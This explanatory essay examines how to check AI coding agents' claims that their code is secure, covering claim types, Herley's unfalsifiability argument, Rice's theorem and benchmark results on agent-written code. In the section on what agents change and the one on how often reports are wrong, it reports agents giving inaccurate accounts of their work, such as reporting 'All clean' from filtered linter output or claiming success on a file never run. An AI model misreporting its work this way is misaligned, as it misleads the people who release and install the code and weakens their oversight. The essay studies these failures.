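# Checking whether code written by AI agents is as secure as they say

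## The kinds of security claim, and what it takes to settle one

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change software over many steps with little human direction. When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report, in which it often claims that the new code is secure, that a known flaw is gone, or that someone else's program has a flaw. People rely on these claims when they release software or install a fix. Checking a claim takes separate work, and how much depends on exactly what the agent claimed.

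Suppose a small firm asks an agent to build a file-sharing service where users log in, upload documents and send each other links. The agent delivers the code with the message "all tests pass and the code is secure". The claim about tests is fairly precise, since anyone with the code and the tests can run them again. The claim about security is neither true nor false until it specifies who should be kept from seeing which files. For example, each download link might end in a number, and the code might check that the visitor has logged in but not that they may see that particular file. A user who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address then gets somebody else's document. If the only users are six partners who share all their papers anyway, this exposes nothing the firm meant to withhold. If the same service is on the public internet with free registration, any stranger can sign up and read every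 file.

Settings outside the code can make the same difference. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in which 2,707 samples keep the source code the same but change the deployment around it, so that a network rule or an access boundary decides whether an attack can succeed.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, defines a claim as a true-false statement about an unambiguously defined property, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. "The code is secure" has none of these parts. To supply them, the firm has to name a threat model (its assumptions about what an attacker wants, can reach and can do), a version of the code, a way of deploying it and a period. A version that can be true or false might read:

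> A person who has an ordinary account and can send any request to the service cannot read, change or delete a file that its owner has not shared with them. This claim holds for 90 days from release, for revision 212 of the service with the library versions listed alongside it, running on one server behind the firm's firewall.

This claim is false if the service uses the numbered links, and anyone with a second account can show that. It is also much narrower than the original claim, since it doesn't cover an attacker who floods the service with traffic until it stops, or an employee of the hosting company who copies the disk. An owner who worries about either needs a further claim, and can now see that it is missing.

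### Basic terms

A bug is any defect that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended, such as the service showing upload times in the wrong time zone. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to prevent, such as the missing check on downloads. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) tie the word to the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", so calling a flaw a vulnerability assumes that someone has decided what users may do.

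An exploit is an input or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, in this case changing one digit. A proof of concept is a demonstration that the vulnerability can be triggered, such as a ten-line script that opens two accounts, uploads a file from one and downloads it from the other. A patch is a code change meant to remove the flaw, here a check that the visitor is on the list of people who may see the file. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day while attackers know of it and defenders do not, and an N-day once someone has documented and patched it (Aitel and Geer, *AI and Secure Code Generation*, 2025). N-days remain dangerous because a published patch shows attackers where to look and many users install it late.

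A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public identifier, such as CVE-2004-2761, that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign the numbers, and the assigner is often the software's maker. The threshold is deliberately low. The CVE Program asks for "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, and tells assigners who cannot reach a clear decision to issue a number anyway, so that people can refer to the issue. MITRE, the non-profit that serves as an assigner of last resort, assesses the evidence "to the extent practical" and requires submitters to express a good-faith belief that the vulnerability is valid. A CVE number therefore does not prove that a flaw is real. The lack of one is also weak evidence that the file-sharing service is secure, because the rules advise against numbers for products that were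 never publicly available, so a service that the firm built for itself would have none even if its code were bad.

### Absence, existence and repair claims

The agent's message to the firm was an absence claim, a claim that code has no vulnerabilities, or none of a stated kind. If a second agent had examined the service and written "any user can download any file by changing the number in the link", it would have made an existence claim, a claim that code has a particular vulnerability. If the first agent had then added the missing check and reported the problem fixed, it would have made a repair claim, a claim that a change to the code has removed a known vulnerability.

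| Claim | What would show it true | What would show it false | Who bears the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence: "no user can read another's unshared files" | An argument that covers every action open to the attacker in the threat model | One exploit that works under the stated conditions | The owner, or whoever else has to rely on the claim |
| Existence: "changing the number in the link opens other people's files" | A proof of concept that works on the named version and deployment | A demonstration that no attacker can reach the flaw, or that a safeguard blocks every route to it | The finder at first, then the maintainers who triage the report |
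| Repair: "the new check removes the flaw" | Evidence that the cause is gone on every route, in the version that users run | A variant of the old exploit that still works | The author of the patch, then the reviewer and whoever installs it |

An absence claim can be refuted by one working exploit but can't be proved by any number of failed attacks. AWS makes the same point about automated checking, noting that an exploit either works or fails, whereas a judgment that code is safe "has no such oracle". Existence claims are easier to confirm than to refute for the same reason. AWS gives the example of a web page that passes a visitor's input to a database. The code looks open to a well-known attack, in which attackers hide database commands in ordinary input, but the page handles the input so that it can't run as a command. To reject a report that the page is vulnerable, a maintainer has to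 show that the attack can't work, which is itself a small absence claim.

A repair claim combines the other two, since it presupposes that a flaw existed and asserts that it is gone. It is narrower than a general absence claim because the checker knows which flaw to look for. A fix can still be incomplete, and the CVE rules let assigners treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability.

The last column of the table matters more when an AI agent makes the claim. An agent can produce any of the three claims with almost no effort, but somebody else has to check them. For an existence claim, this checking is called triage, which means deciding whether a reported vulnerability is real, new and serious.

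### True, justified and settled

Whether a security claim is true depends only on the code and its surroundings, but whether it is justified depends on the evidence available. A claim can be true but unjustified, as when an agent writes "secure" without checking anything and happens to be right. A claim can also be false even though the firm has good grounds to believe it, for example because it hired competent auditors for two weeks and they overlooked a preview page that skips the check on who may see a file.

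ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, and they make this distinction by separating valid arguments from sound ones. An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. "Every route to a file checks who may see it, so no user can open a file that nobody has shared with them" is valid, but it is unsound because the preview page doesn't make that check. A reader can judge validity from the argument alone, but somebody has to inspect each route to establish soundness.

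Settling a claim means reaching a verdict, true or false, that the parties concerned have reason to accept. For the file-sharing service, the parties might be the firm, its clients and an insurer. Evidence that satisfies the firm may not satisfy the insurer, so the parties need some agreement on what evidence will count and who will judge. ISS's *claim*, a glossary entry from the Serbian standards institute, reproduces a condition from ISO/IEC 17029, a standard for bodies that check other people's claims. The condition is that a claim should be capable of consistent evaluation against specified requirements, so two competent checkers working separately ought to reach the same answer. "The code is secure" names no requirements, so the checkers have no reason to agree on it. A settled verdict can still be wrong, and a new exploit would reopen the question.

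Some claims are never settled. When a party contests a published CVE record, the record can carry a "disputed" tag, which may be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, a podcast episode with members of the CVE Program's board. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a disagreement about what to do with "permanently disputed records". One suggestion was that a group with several perspectives should make final determinations; others saw more value in showing both sides on the record. More testing would not end every such dispute. The CVE rules name insecure default settings as a likely source of disagreement, and in those cases the parties can agree on how the software behaves but disagree about whether users should have expected it.

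### Two hard cases

Suppose the numbered links stay in the service for the whole 90 days and nobody tries another number. The rewritten claim is still false throughout, because it is about what a user can do. A clean access log supports a different claim, that nobody read other people's files. The two claims are easy to confuse because a period without incidents feels like evidence of security.

Code that nobody has attacked can also be harmless, however. Aitel and Geer call a flaw a hazard, which becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably exploit it. They describe a web server with vulnerable code that attackers can't reach with malicious data because the network configuration or some other layer blocks it. An absence claim about that server in that deployment would be true even though the code contains a flaw, but it would become false once an administrator opened the network. Access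 logs may look identical whether a flaw is unreachable or nobody has tried to exploit it yet, so someone has to examine the deployment to find out which is the case.

The other hard case is code that was secure until something it depends on changed. Suppose the agent has fixed the links, and the service uses a library (ready-made code written by other people) to unpack compressed uploads. The library's developers publish a new version with a flaw that lets a malicious upload overwrite any file on the server, and the firm's system installs it automatically, with no change to the agent's code. If the claim listed the library versions, as the rewritten one does, it is still true of the old combination but does not apply to the service now running. A claim that covered the service with all future updates would have become false when the new version was installed, and the agent would have been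 vouching for code that other people had not yet written.

If the flaw had instead been in the library all along and a researcher found it only in the second month, the claim was false from the first day, although it may have been justified until the discovery. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, was a flaw of this kind. Aitel and Geer describe it as a set of correct, innocuous-looking software and hardware interactions that together let attackers extract sensitive data. The disclosure changed what people knew about programs on those processors without changing the programs.

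Software can also become insecure without being changed. The CVE Program accepts that advances in computing power may make an existing cryptographic algorithm insecure, and that assigners may treat the result as a new vulnerability. For the firm, a security claim therefore needs an end date or a list of events that would require a new check. The rules also cover products that are vulnerable through their use of another product. Each program that used the other product insecurely gets its own CVE number if there was a secure way to use it. Otherwise, a single number covers them all.

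### What agents change

All of this applied to human programmers too, but agents produce more code, and it is hard to tell from their reports where they are unsure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse) that agents had submitted to popular software projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and about 23 percent had only other agents as recorded reviewers. Roughly one in six had a recorded human reviewer. The share that people looked at may well be higher, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Reviewing such code also seems to take people longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

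*The End of Code Review* (2026) responds to the same pressure with the opposite conclusion, that agents should take over review entirely. It argues that human feedback routinely takes more than a day and that mandatory human sign-off creates only an appearance of assurance. The complaint about delay is fair, and a tired reviewer's approval may provide little assurance. But a reviewing agent's approval is also an absence claim, and its value depends on how often such agents are wrong.

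The wording of an agent's report gives little indication of how much the agent checked. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent ran a linter, a program that scans source code for likely mistakes, and filtered its output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean," although the line showed only that the run had finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In that experiment, the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, so an admission of failure was fairly good evidence. Claims of success needed checking, since all nine unsupported reports claimed completion.

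Neither example concerns security, where the reader has less evidence. Users soon notice when a feature is missing, but ordinary use gives them no reason to notice that a check on downloads is missing. They may also trust the code too much from the start. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) warned in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* that users may perceive AI-generated code as more secure than code written by people.

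Better records would help with part of this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes recording the task, the starting revision, the commands run, the tests observed and the final revision for each attempt. With such a record, the firm could check the agent's statement about the tests and know which version of the code the statement referred to. The firm would still have to write the threat model, because a log of the agent's work doesn't show which files the firm wants to protect or from whom.

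## Why code can be shown insecure but never observed to be secure

One working exploit can refute the claim that code has no vulnerabilities, but no number of failed attacks can prove that claim. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) works out what this asymmetry implies for claims about security.

### Herley's argument

Herley counts a system as secure if it will avoid bad outcomes. He leaves open what a bad outcome is, and assumes only that people will recognise one when it occurs. The argument then runs as follows:

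1. To call a system secure is to say something about the future, namely that no bad outcome will occur.
2. If the claim states no interval, no quiet period rules a bad outcome out, because it may still be to come.
3. So no observation can place a system among the secure ones.

Herley reports using a six-character, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years neither show that the password is secure nor refute a prediction that someone will eventually guess it, because someone could still guess it tomorrow. A single successful guess would show that the password is insecure and confirm the prediction.

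The argument treats security as a claim about the future because a firm deciding whether to release a service wants to know what will happen to its files afterwards. This premise is the most open to challenge. An owner could instead define a secure system as one that nobody has broken into so far, and a clean history would then prove it secure, but that definition wouldn't help the firm decide. The argument also assumes that people recognise bad outcomes, which is, if anything, generous. A thief who copies a document leaves the original in place, so the firm may not know whether anyone has broken in already.

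### Sufficient and necessary measures

The argument also affects advice about how to make systems secure. Let S be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes, and M the set of systems that use some protective measure, such as asking for a code from the user's phone at login. "The measure is sufficient for security" means that every member of M belongs to S (M ⊆ S). One successful attack on a system with the measure refutes this. "The measure is necessary for security" means that every member of S belongs to M (S ⊆ M). Refuting this would require a secure system without the measure, and no observation can identify a system as secure.

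| Claim | Observation that would confirm it | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "This code is secure" | None | A successful attack |
| "This code is insecure" | A successful attack | None |
| "This measure is sufficient for security" | None | A successful attack on a system that has the measure |
| "This measure is necessary for security" | None | None |

New attacks give people reasons to add security measures, but no observation gives them a reason to drop one, so a mistaken belief that a measure is necessary can last indefinitely. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account, which is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another. If people treat it as necessary, a user with 100 accounts and random passwords of moderate strength has to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of π.

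A reviewing agent makes a claim of this kind when it tells the firm it "must" add another check to be secure. An engineer may still show that the check is redundant in this program, for instance because an earlier line already does the same thing. That argument relies on how the code works, so nobody has to observe that the service is secure.

### Other ways to define security

Herley considers whether a different definition of security would avoid the problem. One option is to define security as meeting a list of goals, for example that every download checks the visitor's permissions and that every login expires after an hour. People can then observe whether a system meets the goals. Finding an attack that the list did not anticipate would also refute the claim that the goals are sufficient to prevent harm. However, meeting this definition doesn't guarantee what the owner cares about, because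 an attacker could still read the files by a route the list doesn't cover. Owners usually respond to such an attack by adding a goal, which suggests that their real aim was to avoid harm.

Another option is to call a system secure only if bad outcomes cannot happen. The firm's rewritten claim, about what a person with an ordinary account can do, is of this type. This definition gives the owner everything that Herley's original one did, because something that can't happen won't. But nobody can observe that an event is impossible, so someone has to prove it, and the proof needs assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack can refute the assumption that attackers cannot do something, such as solve a certain mathematical problem quickly, but nothing can refute the assumption that they can do something, such as get the file of stored passwords, because they might not have done it yet. Proofs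 can therefore support claims that a security measure is sufficient, but claims that a measure is necessary still depend on an untestable assumption.

The remaining option is to treat security as a matter of degree and say that a measure improves it. This fits how practitioners think, and it allows a comparison between people who use the measure and people who don't. Fewer break-ins among users would be good support for the claim, but its defenders can still explain away a finding of no difference. The measure may be like a lifeboat, which makes no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers may also have an easier route for the moment, or the attack may be too rare to measure. For an attack that affects one user in a million each year, Herley estimates that a significant result would probably require observing millions of users for several years.

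The claim becomes testable if its defenders say in advance under what conditions a difference should appear. They could also choose a measurable substitute for security, such as the number of guesses a password withstands. By that measure, an eight-character password with mixed characters generally beats a six-digit PIN, but we can't infer from this whether an attacker will try guessing.

### Adding a date and a threat model

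A narrower claim about what will happen in a fixed period can be checked once the period ends. Herley's argument allows for this, since its central step holds only "unless an interval is specified". For example, by day 91 a firm with reliable logs can find out whether anyone read another user's unshared files in the 90 days after release. But the firm had to decide whether to release the code on day zero, and the result does not cover day 91 onwards.

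Setting a date helps less with a claim about what attackers can do, because 90 days without an incident don't show that an attack is impossible. A threat model is more useful because it defines which actions count. If the attacker can only send requests from an ordinary account, and the service has a manageable number of routes to a file, a checker can examine every route and argue that none is open.

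A narrow claim doesn't cover what the firm leaves out, including kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Somebody also has to establish that the real deployment matches the description. Narrow claims are easier to settle partly because they answer less of the owner's original question, though people can still agree to work with them for a limited time.

### Claims that a flaw exists

A claim that a flaw exists, by contrast, is easier to confirm than to refute. An attempt to reproduce the flaw may fail only because the checker used a different version, setting or machine. Zenbleed, a flaw in some AMD processors that became public in 2023, is an extreme case. It let a program read data belonging to other programs on the same machine, but *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (Böhme, 2025) describes how the attacker had to trigger three events inside the processor within a precise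 window of time. A maintainer who tried this on another make of processor, or got the timing slightly wrong, would have seen nothing unusual.

A failed attack is stronger evidence against an exact claim than against a vague one. If a report gives the version, the settings and the request to send, and that request fails under those conditions, the report is probably wrong. A claim like "Attackers could get into this service" can't be tested this way. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley says that if he calls a computer insecure, nobody can ever prove him wrong, even if the best experts have called it impenetrable. He suggests asking what evidence would change the speaker's mind. An agent that warns of possible vulnerabilities without answering that question leaves the maintainers to prove that none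 exist.

### Rice's theorem

We can also analyse a program's source code without running it, but Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what we can calculate this way. The theorem applies to any yes-or-no question about what programs do when they run, such as "does it ever send this private file to a stranger?" Unless the answer is the same for every program, no program can answer the question correctly in all cases. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "password".

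To see why, suppose a checker always reported correctly whether a program sends the file. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where it can't reach the file, and sends the file if P finishes. The new program sends the file exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, because one could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A coding agent is also a program, so the limit applies however capable the model is.

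The theorem rules out only a single method that always gives an answer, is always right and works on every program. People can still prove things about some programs. A program that prints the date and stops will never send the file, and the proof is short. People have also proved security properties of much larger programs, such as seL4, the core of an operating system.

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, includes Rice's theorem among the obstacles to security guarantees but notes that such limits have never stopped progress in practice. Tools work around these limits by allowing some errors. Some consider more behaviour than the program has and report flaws that don't exist, while others examine only part of its behaviour and miss real ones. Even a tool of the first kind can lead a developer to overlook a real flaw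 if it raises too many false alarms.

Rice's theorem is therefore a poor reason to reject a proof about the file-sharing service. It is better to ask whether the proof describes the service that is running. Herley and van Oorschot argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that no one can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks, because a proof is about a mathematical model. People can investigate whether the real system satisfies the model's assumptions only by looking at the system. Herley and van Oorschot still value proofs, because a proof "concentrates doubt on the assumptions" and leaves fewer things to check.

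### Böhme's account of why guarantees fail

Böhme gives nine reasons why people can't make fully reliable statements about the security of software. Some concern the choice of what to check. In 2023, researchers found that the image-cropping tool in Android 9, which Google introduced in 2018, left the cropped part in the file. Someone who cropped a card number out of a picture could still have shared the number. Böhme uses this as an example of a requirement that people recognised only in hindsight. Even when people know a requirement, they have to turn it into something a tool can check. They might turn "Attackers must not run their own code" into a list of forbidden commands, and an attacker can then look for a command that isn't on it.

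A running system can also have flaws that are absent from the model used to analyze it. A widely used implementation of SHA-3, a method for computing digital fingerprints of data, contained a memory error that let attackers bypass its protection, although the method was sound. Spectre, the processor flaw from 2018, broke a confidentiality guarantee that researchers had proved for seL4, because their model did not include the timing differences that Spectre exploits. Testing, meanwhile, covers only some of a program's possible runs. Developers had spent years fuzzing Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions, by running it on very many generated inputs. Someone found a one-line error that could crash it only by reading the code carefully.

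The rest of Böhme's reasons are about people and what they trust. Every check relies on tools that may be faulty or malicious. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that secretly adds a vulnerability to other programs and copies the code that does this into new versions of itself. Reading the source code of the compiler or the programs would not reveal the tampering. People also have to weigh security against other aims. Microsoft's browser team found that switching off one speed optimisation could block about half of the Chrome exploits seen in real attacks, but browsers need to be fast.

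People find flaws only if they have a reason to look. Böhme points out that a system with many published vulnerabilities may be more secure than one with none, because more people have examined it.

Böhme concludes from these examples that people must generally assume any sufficiently large system contains exploitable flaws. The examples are good evidence that guarantees fail in many ways, but they can't show that every large system has a flaw. By Herley's standard, no observation could refute Böhme's claim, particularly because "sufficiently large" has no fixed meaning. The conclusion is more convincing as a cautious working assumption than as a finding about all software.

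Böhme also overstates the case in *Guarantees in Software Security* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, where he writes that a technique's failure to detect a flaw has "absolutely no bearing" on whether one exists. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no flaw, but it makes a flaw less likely if the search would probably have found one.

### Learning from counterexamples

Böhme proposes treating every successful attack as a counterexample to the method that was supposed to prevent it. The developers choose a method for protecting their software, and they or others then try to break the software. When somebody succeeds, the developers repair the software, work out why the method missed the flaw, and change the method so that it would catch the most general form of the attack. Then they start again. If the method is a mathematical proof, changing it can mean adding a missing requirement,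 dropping a false assumption or correcting the proof tool. Böhme takes the idea from the philosophers Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories improve through attempts to refute them, and Imre Lakatos, who argued that mathematical theorems develop in a similar way.

In the file-sharing service, the counterexample would be the download link that works for the wrong user. Adding the missing check repairs that link. The developers would then ask why their tests had passed, and might find that every test used only one account. If they then required tests to try each route to a file from a second account, they would also find the preview page that skips the check.

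This process has no natural end. Developers stop when they find no more counterexamples, but that may only mean they have stopped looking hard. *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* accepts this and measures security by the cost of an attack. Böhme argues that if a company offers a reward for vulnerabilities and nobody claims it, an attack on the system costs at least as much as the reward. That holds only if capable people looked and would rather sell to the company than to another buyer. Böhme's 2024 paper reports that brokers have paid 2.5 to 3 million dollars for a complete set of exploits that takes lasting control of a phone, so an unclaimed reward of a few thousand dollars would be weak evidence that a phone is secure.

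Herley and van Oorschot recommend a similar attitude for security research as a whole. They argue that ordinary scientific methods apply to security even though attackers adapt and technology changes quickly. Biologists also study organisms that evolve in response to defences, and no science can confirm a general claim by collecting favourable cases. Scientists most trust claims that have survived serious attempts to refute them. In security, by contrast, many beliefs went untested for decades. For example, organisations required users to change their passwords regularly until an experiment showed that many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones.

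Herley and van Oorschot regard the gap between proofs and real systems as impossible to close, while Böhme presents his method as resolving it. But Böhme agrees that a proof never guarantees anything about the deployed system, so they disagree less than it seems. He expects repeated attacks and corrections to narrow the gap, but he offers this as a research programme and has not measured how quickly the gap narrows or whether new software widens it again.

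*How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* also suggests that developers report their failure to find counterexamples instead of claiming that their defences work. Instead of writing "The service is secure", an agent could write "From a second account, I requested a private file through each of the nine download routes, and every request failed." The firm could then send the same requests and look for a tenth route.

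## How often coding agents are wrong about the security of their code

When an agent tells a firm that its code is secure, the firm would like to know how often such claims are wrong. Most researchers have instead measured how often agents write insecure code. The two rates can differ because an agent can write insecure code without claiming that it's secure. The agent might say nothing about security, or admit that it never checked who can open which file.

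Suppose an agent writes 100 working programs, of which 80 are insecure. If it calls all 100 secure, 80 of its claims are false. If it calls only 50 of them secure, the number of false claims depends on which 50 it chose. It could be as low as 30, if the 50 include all 20 secure programs, or as high as 50, if they include none.

| Programs the agent calls secure | Fewest possible false claims | Most possible false claims |
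|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

An agent that usually writes insecure code could therefore still give reliable reports, if it called only the secure programs secure. An agent that writes 95 secure programs out of 100 and calls all 100 secure is rarely wrong, but its reports don't help anyone find the five insecure ones.

### How often agents write insecure code

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) put agents in situations where a human programmer had once introduced a vulnerability. They started with 4,993 known flaws in C and C++ projects and searched for the change that had introduced each one. To confirm each change, they ran a program designed to trigger the flaw. The program had to trigger it just after the change, but not just before the change or after the eventual fix. This and further filtering left 105 tasks from 41 projects,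 all involving memory-safety errors, which can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't.

For each task, the agent receives the project as it stood before the flawed change and a description of the new feature, with no mention of security. The researchers run the project's tests and compare the results with those of the human programmer's version. They also run the program that triggers the original flaw, and scan the new code with Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for suspicious patterns. A solution counts as correct and secure only if it passes all three checks.

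The agent software SWE-agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best, producing code that worked and passed the security checks in 23.8 percent of the tasks. It produced working code in 46.7 percent, so about half of its working solutions failed a security check. Across three agents and five models, the code both worked and passed the checks in an average of 11.6 percent of the tasks.

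*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a similar benchmark built from Python projects. (Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it with little review.) For each task, the researchers took a change that had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix, deleted the flawed feature and asked agents to write it again. Functional tests check whether the feature works, and separate security tests check for the known vulnerability. The researchers kept a task only if the flawed human-written version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both.

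The published version of SusVibes has 186 tasks, with solutions averaging 175 lines. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57.0 percent of the tasks, but code that also passed the security tests in only 11.8 percent, so about 79 percent of its working solutions were insecure. The secure score excludes the 43 percent of solutions that didn't work, whether or not they had the flaw, so it doesn't show that 88 percent of all solutions were insecure.

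One of the insecure solutions was a password-checking function for Django, a popular web framework. It accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but when an account had no usable password, it returned immediately instead of taking the usual time. An attacker who measured the delay could work out which user names existed.

Both benchmarks consist entirely of tasks that a human programmer got wrong, so the results can't show whether agents write less secure code than people do. Agents may do much better on ordinary features. Tenzai had five agents each build the same three applications from identical instructions and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 results, an average of 4.6 per application, according to SecurityWeek. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to features where people had already failed, but the count also depends on how thoroughly Tenzai searched and what it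 regarded as a vulnerability.

### Results for newer models

The models in both papers are now old. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists results for newer ones on a 200-task version of SusVibes. Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in low scores, but its results are the most extensive available for models from the first half of 2026. The table below shows some of these results. The last column is the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones.

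| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.3 | 48.0% | 14.5% | 30% |
| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |

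How often an agent writes working code is a poor guide to how often its code is secure. Cursor produced working code equally often with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it produced secure code more than twice as often with GPT-5.5. In *Agent Security League*, Endor Labs' report on the benchmark, Compagna (2026) concluded that agents were getting better at writing working code but not secure code. This now seems slightly too pessimistic. Cursor did produce more secure solutions with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.3 mainly because it produced more working ones. But with Claude Code, the secure share of working solutions rose from 13 percent with Sonnet 4 to 20 percent with Opus 4.8, which Endor Labs tested after the report came out.

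The newest result in Endor Labs' table is from 30 May 2026. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that in June Claude Fable 5 scored 59.8 percent for working code and 19.0 percent for secure code in Endor Labs' tests. Hyrax wrongly describes the tasks as repairs of vulnerable code, so its account needs some caution. Neither source covers the models of autumn 2026.

### How often agents' reports are wrong

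These figures don't measure what the agents said about their code. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' final reports, but it looked at claims about tests, not security.

The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 102 tasks that each required repairing a bug in a Python project. In most runs, they added an obstacle, such as read-only source files, unreadable tests, or the absence of a necessary library. An agent had up to 80 steps. To finish, it filled in a form in which it summarized its work, answered yes or no to whether it had verified the repair, and could explain why if it had not. In half of the runs, it could instead hand the task to a person by writing a ticket that described the problem.

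When an obstacle was permanent and the agent couldn't write a ticket, it was supposed to finish with "not verified". Agents did so in 51 percent of these runs. In about a third, they used all 80 steps without finishing. In the other 15 percent or so, they stopped on their own without marking the repair as unverified. Some of those agents may have found another valid way to test their work, so we can't treat the 15 percent as false claims.

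The researchers used a program to compare each final report with the record of what the agent had done and seen. It checked whether the report named the obstacle and cited something from that run, such as an error message. Claims of successful verification had to meet a stricter standard. The record had to show that the agent had successfully run a relevant check in the real project, on the version of the code it delivered. This standard would catch an agent that tested one version and submitted another, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in *AgentSWE*.

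Agents claimed successful verification in 5,674 of 16,107 runs, but very few of these claims received this stricter check. The researchers found support for 37 claims and contradicted 17, leaving 5,620 unresolved. The share of claims that the record contradicts could therefore be anywhere from 0.30 percent (17 of 5,674), if it contradicts none of the unresolved claims, to 99.35 percent, if it contradicts all of them.

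Dividing 17 by the 54 claims that the researchers resolved gives 31 percent, which would be a fair estimate only if those 54 were typical of the rest. Chen, Zhao and colleagues warn that the audit is too small to support a general rate of false claims. Even a complete audit would show whether the claims were justified but not whether the repairs worked.

Almost all of the tickets about permanent obstacles described the obstacle fully, but 35.7 percent gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress, including what it had changed and whether it had verified the changes. If agents report on security in the same way, the missing details would be the ones a firm needs most. For example, the firm might learn that a server was unreachable, but not whether the agent ever tried to open a private file from a second account.

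### Whether agents know which code is insecure

Researchers could check whether an agent's confidence is justified by asking it how likely each of its programs is to be secure and comparing the answers with the results. An agent is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the programs to which it gives a 90 percent chance turn out to be secure. SecureVibeBench and SusVibes score the code without considering the agent's confidence in it. Either benchmark would suit the experiment because its tasks already come with a test for a particular flaw, though the tests would reveal only some of the false claims.

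The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues asked SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet to predict its own mistakes. Before writing any code, the agent had to choose the relevant types of weakness from a list of all those in the benchmark. It chose 7.2 types per task on average, although the average task tested only 1.1. Its choices included 67 percent of the tested types when its solution then worked and was secure, and still included 56 percent when the solution worked but was insecure.

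So the agent often named the right weakness and then wrote code that had it. Its predictions were only slightly better in the tasks where it succeeded, so a firm couldn't have used them to separate secure code from insecure code. Only about one in ten of the weaknesses it chose was tested by the task, but this is a less serious failing, because some of the others may have been sensible concerns that the tests didn't cover.

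Asking for predictions made the code somewhat more secure. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8 to 14.5 percent, but the share that worked at all fell from 57.0 to 50.0 percent. When the researchers told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share that both worked and were secure reached only 15.1 percent. This suggests that a lack of warning is only part of the problem. An agent may truthfully report that it considered the security risks and still have written vulnerable code.

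People have also had trouble judging the security of code written with AI. In a 2022 experiment at Stanford University, Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but trusted their code more. AI tools then mostly suggested code for a person to accept or reject. Pearce and colleagues had tested one of these tools, GitHub Copilot, and found that about 40 percent of its suggestions were vulnerable, according to Chen, Huang and colleagues.

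Later benchmarks have confirmed that insecure code is still common now that agents write whole features. But they don't study users, so they can't show whether people still trust the code too much, a problem Ji and colleagues warned about in 2024. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 percent of respondents used vibe coding and 90 percent of those users found it satisfactory. That survey doesn't answer the question either, because someone can be satisfied with a program without having thought about its security.

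### How reliable the measurements are

A benchmark result is also a claim about the security of code, and it can be wrong for several reasons, including chance. In SecureVibeBench, the best combination solved 25 of 105 tasks (23.8 percent), and the second-best solved 20. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the margin of error on the best score is about plus or minus eight percentage points, so the order of the top few could easily change with a different set of tasks.

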